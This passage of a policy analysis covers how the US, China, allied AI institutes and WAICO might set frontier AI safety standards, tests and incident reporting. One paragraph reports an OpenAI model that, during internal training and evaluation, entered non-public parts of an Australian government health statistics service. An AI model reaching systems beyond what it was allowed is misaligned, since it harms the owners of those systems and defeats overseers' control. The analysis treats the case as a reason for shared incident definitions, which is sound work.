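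Singer and colleagues conclude that countries may get further by adopting safety ideas for their own reasons than by negotiating formal agreements. That seems right for broad concerns such as loss of control, but the approach works less well for measurements, because two countries that adopt the same idea separately are unlikely to choose the same test.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

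Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects that China and the United States could usefully discuss. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers read them in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of governance discussed. Two researchers independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion.

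| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; models that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
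| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement was strongest on the subjects that matter least for frontier safety. On dangerous capabilities, both countries worried about chemical and biological weapons but assessed the danger differently. CAICT, a Chinese state institute, tested models for hazardous chemical information under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much a model would add to what a weapons maker could already do. A model that refuses to name a poison passes the first test but could still fail the second by helping someone fix a laboratory procedure.

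These findings are already dated. The executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them in a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. TC260 has also since written much more about catastrophic risks. Besides, documents don't fully show what experts can agree on. Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap on risk assessment, yet SC 42, where both countries vote, already has a standard on managing AI risk.

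They recommend that the two governments discuss dangerous capabilities directly and that technical discussions at ISO or a new forum be limited to commercial product safety. This would protect military secrets, but it would also keep most of a frontier safety standard away from the committee where Chinese and American experts already work together. Some parts of such a standard, such as a rule on which test records to keep, need not reveal anything secret.

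### Official talks

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office. Asia Society blames this mainly on the talks' reliance on general diplomats and White House staff, with no technical institution to keep them going. The change of president may be enough to explain the lapse, since Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

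Beijing announced a new AI dialogue after Trump visited in May 2026, but a month later Washington had issued no statement. Relations looked worse on 14 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI's risks that described its development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, and argues that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards.

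The reply let Beijing criticise an American company without answering the company's warnings about safety. But the objection to the race is reasonable in one respect, because a Chinese expert who helps improve an American safety test has more trouble defending the work at home if the test's sponsors say they aim to defeat China's political system.

Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered such steps important. The White House announced the dialogue as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China announced it as an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference in names is probably harmless unless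 one side later argues that a less advanced model falls outside the agreement.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would be the part of the dialogue most useful for standards. China's public summary did not mention such an exchange. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, what they would report or how they would respond.

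Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This agreement is broader than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, but it doesn't help anyone test AI models.

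Asia Society expects bureaucracy to limit what the dialogue can achieve, even if both leaders want it to succeed. In each country, the people with authority are not the ones who know how to test frontier models. Bessent's Treasury leads for the United States but has little experience with AI. The American testing centre has the experts but cannot stop a model's release, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. China's foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot give orders to the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the security services. CnAISDA is also an awkward counterpart for an American government agency because it is a network.

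This argument explains why a promise to share testing practices could fail, but leaders can change institutions if they care enough. Each government could name a technical team and allow it to exchange a specified set of documents with the other. If they don't, that would be evidence of reluctance as much as of bureaucracy.

### What contact could leak and what separation costs

The main security objection to shared work is that a better method for testing a model's hacking skills can also help people use the model for hacking. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, the benchmark that decides which models need a government cyber evaluation is classified. American officials could hardly share its details with China, or propose the same threshold to SC 42, without revealing something about how the United States attacks and defends networks.

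Access to models causes similar suspicion. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system they cannot examine, but US officials can easily read this as a request for American technology. Both may be right, because assessors need access to find some dangers, and the same access would be valuable to a competitor.

Asia Society suggests that the United States and China start with chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, because neither government wants these weapons to spread. Some material on these risks must stay secret. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. But they also helped the company develop filters for dangerous nuclear questions, and other American developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum. The two governments could similarly discuss how to check a safeguard without sharing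 the questions used to test it.

Shared safety work could also give governments diplomatic cover. Singer and colleagues think Beijing may support CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Foreign experts who work with it could make China look responsible while Chinese developers face few new requirements. Washington can use talks in the same way. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Meetings therefore shouldn't count as progress in themselves, but the risk of diplomatic cover is a weak reason to refuse them, because experts can produce useful tests whatever their governments' motives for sending them.

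Separate testing also has drawbacks. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 5%, while a tester who allows 20 will find that the model succeeds at least once about 64% of the time. If the testers are in different countries and both countries restrict models that score above 20%, only one will restrict this model. Each government might then accuse the other of manipulating its results. Agreeing to report the number of attempts would prevent much of this confusion and reveal almost nothing about how to build a better model.

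Incompatible definitions of an incident could be more dangerous. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, sees a risk of this kind of misreading because the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a warning.

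*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva security centre GCSP, proposes a common definition and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. The definition would include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and behaviour outside intended limits. The last category would cover the Australian case even if nobody came to harm, whereas China's emergency guidelines might not cover it because the model was not yet in service. Seventy-two hours seems too long when a government may be deciding whether it is under attack.

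Defining an AI incident is a good subject for early cooperation because experts can write the definition without seeing each other's models, and a company can report that its model left a test environment without explaining how. SC 42 already has a project on the data an incident report should contain, so Chinese and American experts could start there without waiting for the official dialogue.

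## Moving frontier safety standards to allied venues

SC 42 can define a reportable incident without revealing much about any model, but a test for biological misuse may contain details that no government wants to give a rival. Allies could write the most sensitive standards among themselves first and take them to a universal body later. Several groups of allied governments and companies already publish advice on frontier models, though none has produced a formal standard. To get an allied text through SC 42, the allies would also need votes from many countries that had no part in writing it.

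### Fort's three groups

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Kristina Fort compared three groups of countries that could write frontier AI standards with help from government AI safety institutes. The first is the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The second is the United States and China, possibly with the other signatories. The third is all of SC 42.

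Fort rated each group on responsiveness (how fast it can write and revise standards), legitimacy (whether the people and countries affected would trust it) and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Most suitable standards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Risk management; testing and measurement | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
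| United States and China, with or without the others | Medium | Medium | High | Management standards that build trust | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology; connecting systems | Shared methods for interpretability |

A few like-minded countries would probably agree quickly, and their institutes have the technical staff, but China and others might reject the result. Talks between the United States and China could deal directly with their complaints about each other, but would probably be private and exclude most countries, companies and civil society groups. SC 42's broad membership gives its standards authority, but the committee works slowly and normally revises a standard only every five years. Fort thought the three groups could work in parallel, and the Seoul signatories could later submit their drafts to SC 42.

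These ratings are Fort's judgement, not the result of a survey or scoring method, and some are doubtful. Fort rates the Seoul group's legitimacy as low in the table, but in the accompanying text expects its exclusivity to reduce legitimacy only "slightly". Fort rates SC 42's expertise as low because its members are general standards organisations, but those organisations appoint outside experts to do the drafting. For example, China proposed an Alibaba employee to lead the guideline on generative AI risks. Interpretability is also a strange example for SC 42, since Fort cites an American plan that described the subject as unready for standards.

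Later events support some of Fort's choices. Fort suggested that the United States and China start with incident response, and two years later they agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. But their talks had lapsed in between, so even a medium rating for responsiveness looks generous. SC 42 has moved beyond terminology, as the outline of the generative AI guideline covered weapons and loss of control. Fort's case for the Seoul group has weakened most, because it assumed that the members had similar views on safety, and within a year the United States had removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

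### What the allied venues have produced

The closest match to Fort's first group is a network of government AI institutes that started in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was not one of the original Seoul signatories, and Germany and Italy belong only through the EU.

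The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to "advance AI safety" and help governments understand the risks of advanced systems. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and emphasised public trust and the adoption of AI. American preferences may have influenced the new name, but Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name in February 2025.

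A network devoted to measurement could still be very useful for safety, because experts disagree so much about how to test frontier models. In July 2026 it completed guidance for outside evaluators, building on an earlier NIST document. The guidance explains how to choose tests that suit the purpose, adjust prompts to bring out what a model can do, and record settings and scoring methods so that others can compare results. The AI Security Institute expects the members' next guidance to focus on agents.

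According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the first document covers only existing automated tests and leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, expert assessments and human uplift studies. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something, which is the main question about biological misuse. The document is guidance, so no auditor can certify a developer against it.

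Through the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023, the G7 countries and the EU produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework in which companies answer questions about how they identify risks, test their models and secure them, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework isn't a standard, because a company that does hardly any testing can take part by truthfully reporting that. But the common questions make companies easier to compare. They could also become the first draft of a standard on disclosure, because the OECD has the right to make proposals to SC 42.

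Companies do the work at the Frontier Model Forum. Its four founders are American, as are Amazon and Meta, which joined in 2024. The Forum has announced a series of technical reports on how to carry out a frontier safety framework, covering capability assessments, thresholds, safeguards and outside review. The reports are not standards, but the Forum hopes they will help others write standards. They might well influence INCITS 594202x, the American project on frontier risks.

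Those reports may reflect American practice more than allied practice. These six companies are half of the 12 that the Forum lists as having published frameworks. The other six include Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Governments also have no vote at the Forum, so a weak threshold could become common practice without any public authority agreeing to it.

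### From an allied draft to an ISO/IEC standard

Approval by ISO and IEC would give an allied standard international standing that the allies could not give it themselves. World Trade Organization rules favour standards from open bodies, and a regulator in Brazil or Indonesia could adopt an ISO/IEC standard without appearing to join an American group.

An allied text can enter SC 42 by two main routes. Ordinarily, a national standards body proposes it as a first draft, which SC 42's working group can then rewrite. Under the fast-track procedure, a participating member, or an organisation with the highest grade of liaison status, submits a finished standard from elsewhere, which skips the working group and goes straight to the enquiry vote. The network of institutes has no such status, but it could ask a friendly national body such as ANSI to submit the text, or use the European Commission,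 which belongs to the network and has liaison status at SC 42.

The fast track saves years of drafting, but countries that were left out may then raise all their objections at once. This happened with Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format, which Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted to SC 42's parent committee in December 2006. The format failed the vote that ended in September 2007. Only 17 of the 32 participating members that voted were in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and 18 of all 69 votes were negative, just over the permitted quarter. It passed in 2008 after a meeting on the comments led enough countries to change their votes. By then critics had accused companies of packing national committees to influence the result.

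### A shared test for biological misuse

Suppose the network wants a common method for measuring how much a model helps a beginner with laboratory work. Its evaluators ask 40 people to attempt a harmless task with the model and 40 others to attempt it with only a search engine. If 14 people in the first group (35%) and 8 in the second (20%) succeed, the model seems to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the model may have made no difference. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin falls to just under 10 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.

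A standard could therefore specify the minimum size of each group, the time allowed, the tools people may use and what counts as success. None of this would help someone make a weapon, but the institutes would have more reason to withhold the exact laboratory protocols and any ways to bypass a model's safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's institute recommends a similar division, in which evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive biological data and successful attacks.

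The allies then submit the method to SC 42 through the fast track. If all 49 participating members voted, and nobody else did, at least 37 would have to support it. The ten countries in Fort's first group would need 27 more votes, because the EU has no vote of its own. China could block the method with the support of only 12 other countries. Under the same rule, the allies could block a Chinese draft with the support of three others. Two rival groups could therefore easily end up blocking each other's standards.

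Countries might vote no for reasons other than loyalty to China. Few have the laboratories or the money for a study with 320 participants, and their developers might have to pay foreign evaluators. Some would object to any text they had no chance to help write, since approving it would encourage the allies to work the same way next time. China has told the United Nations that a small number of developed countries should not dictate global AI rules, and many developing countries probably agree.

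The secret protocols would also give opponents the technical grounds required for a negative vote. A delegation could reasonably refuse to approve a test if it could not check whether the task was relevant to weapons.

The allies could respond by removing the secret part from the standard and letting each country choose its own tasks. American and Chinese laboratories would then run their studies the same way, but a 15-point gain on an easy task would not mean the same as a 15-point gain on a hard one. Singapore might be able to compare the tasks confidentially, since it belongs to the network and has worked with a Chinese laboratory on red teaming. Asking several countries outside the alliance to help write the public part from the start would be simpler. That would take longer but reveal nothing more, and those countries would have less reason to vote no.

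### What allies gain by working alone

Fort's ratings emphasise the advantage of speed, which the network has partly delivered. The institutes took 20 months from their first meeting to their first guidance, whereas SC 42 took up to 38 months over its AI management standard. But the guidance omits the hardest kinds of test and did not need to pass a formal vote. Excluding China also does not guarantee speed by itself, as the EU's late AI standards show. The institutes may work faster because they are few and specialised, in which case a small group that included China might also be quick.

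Shared values should also help, since allies worry less about one another's gains. On frontier safety, however, their values may matter less than their views on regulation. Every government, including China's, has reason to fear engineered pathogens. It is harder to decide how long a company should delay a valuable model because of a worrying test result, and the United States and the EU disagree about such burdens. The American testing centre's instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation could even apply to European rules. Shared values would be more useful for standards on surveillance or political manipulation, where democracies have more in common with one another than with China.

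The best argument for an allied venue is that it can protect sensitive tests. Governments can share a dangerous protocol with a trusted ally that they would never show to SC 42. But a network of ten may be too large for the most secret material, such as the classified American cyber benchmark. Two or three close allies could probably share such work, but they would be developing tests for their own use, and other countries would have to take the results on trust.

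### Chinese developers and the easiest venue

An allied standard has little influence over developers in China, some of which now build models close to the frontier. Just before a July 2026 conference in Shanghai, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the latest Chinese models as having a broad global following. Many of them have open weights, so anyone can download and modify them.

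Allied institutes can test open Chinese models without permission, as the American centre has done with DeepSeek's. They can publish the results and advise their governments against buying the models. They cannot make a Chinese developer run the test before release, when it would be most useful, and nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have copied it. A Chinese company selling a service in Europe would be easier to influence, because customers or regulators there could require the test before a sale.

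Control over advanced computer chips could give allies more influence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the network of institutes gradually develop into an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Only countries whose rules for frontier AI met the agency's requirements could import the most advanced chips. Outsiders would then have a strong reason to accept the allied standard. But this incentive works only if the United States is willing to sell the chips to countries that comply. American controls already restrict China's supply for strategic reasons, and Chinese officials might doubt that good safety rules would change that.

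Having several venues also lets developers choose the least demanding one. A company whose model did badly on the network's biological test could truthfully say that it had answered the G7 questionnaire, followed the Forum's reports and obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though none of these would show that the model was safe. Regulators and large customers could prevent this by specifying which test they require. Until they do, adding an allied venue may give companies more choice without making them more careful.

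The strongest political objection to an allied venue is that it encourages China to create its own. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how, within about six weeks in 2026, G7 leaders invited the heads of frontier companies to their meeting in France while China prepared to host its own conference in Shanghai. The United Nations held a meeting in Geneva for all 193 member states in the same period, so countries still had a shared place to meet, although it does not write technical standards.

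### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards. India's World notes that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders. The division is not complete, though. Magliveras (2026) lists Kenya among the signatories, and Kenya also belongs to the network of AI institutes.

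WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation outside the United Nations, headquartered in Shanghai. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could start work with very few full members.

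WAICO's formal role in standards is limited. Magliveras explains that the agreement gives WAICO the task of aligning and coordinating its members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, but creates only a council and a secretariat. The council can add other bodies, which could include a technical committee. It decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and as few as 18 could pass a decision. Companies may contribute money if the council approves, so an AI developer could help fund the organisation that coordinates the rules the developer has to follow.

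WAICO could influence safety standards without writing any. Its members could agree on a position before a vote in SC 42, and a dozen participating members voting with China would be enough to defeat an allied draft. But WAICO's members have no duty to vote together, and some do not take part in SC 42. In CEIAS's collection of expert comments, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová expects WAICO to build lasting support for China's positions at the United Nations, and thinks norms may spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model, for example, may find Chinese tests the easiest to use.

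That could be good or bad for safety. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, so WAICO would help if it persuaded the Chinese developers to test more rigorously. The agreement's list of functions doesn't mention testing models. But a Chinese action plan from July 2025 called for shared platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). It also called for ITU, ISO and IEC to write safety standards faster, which suggests that China did not intend to abandon those universal bodies.

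It is harder to say whether WAICO is a response to exclusion. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, eight months after the allied institutes launched their network without China. That September, Geopolitechs expected WAICO to replace CnAISDA as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. A Chinese research institute has since contrasted WAICO with exclusive groups such as the Hiroshima process, according to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). Because any state can join, China can present WAICO as the fairer alternative.

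But China had other reasons to create WAICO. Much of its agenda concerns training, access to technology and the gap between rich and poor countries. Blablová sees it mainly as a new institution for work that China was already doing with individual countries. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) describes a Chinese effort to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance, well beyond technical standards. In remarks quoted by India's World, Basu says Beijing wants to demonstrate leadership while Washington is "rapidly retreating" from setting global norms. On this account, American absence from global forums gave China its opportunity, and the allied network mattered much less.

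China also has a vote in SC 42 and leads many AI projects in ISO and IEC, so nobody has excluded it from formal standards work. Exclusion from the allied groups probably made WAICO easier to justify and perhaps more attractive to other countries, but China would quite likely have founded something similar anyway. If the allies adopted a binding threshold among themselves and WAICO then wrote a competing one, that would be much stronger evidence of retaliation. The two sides could still avoid competing thresholds on biological misuse, because the Chinese institute that criticised exclusive groups also said China and the United States could work together on models that could help make bioweapons.
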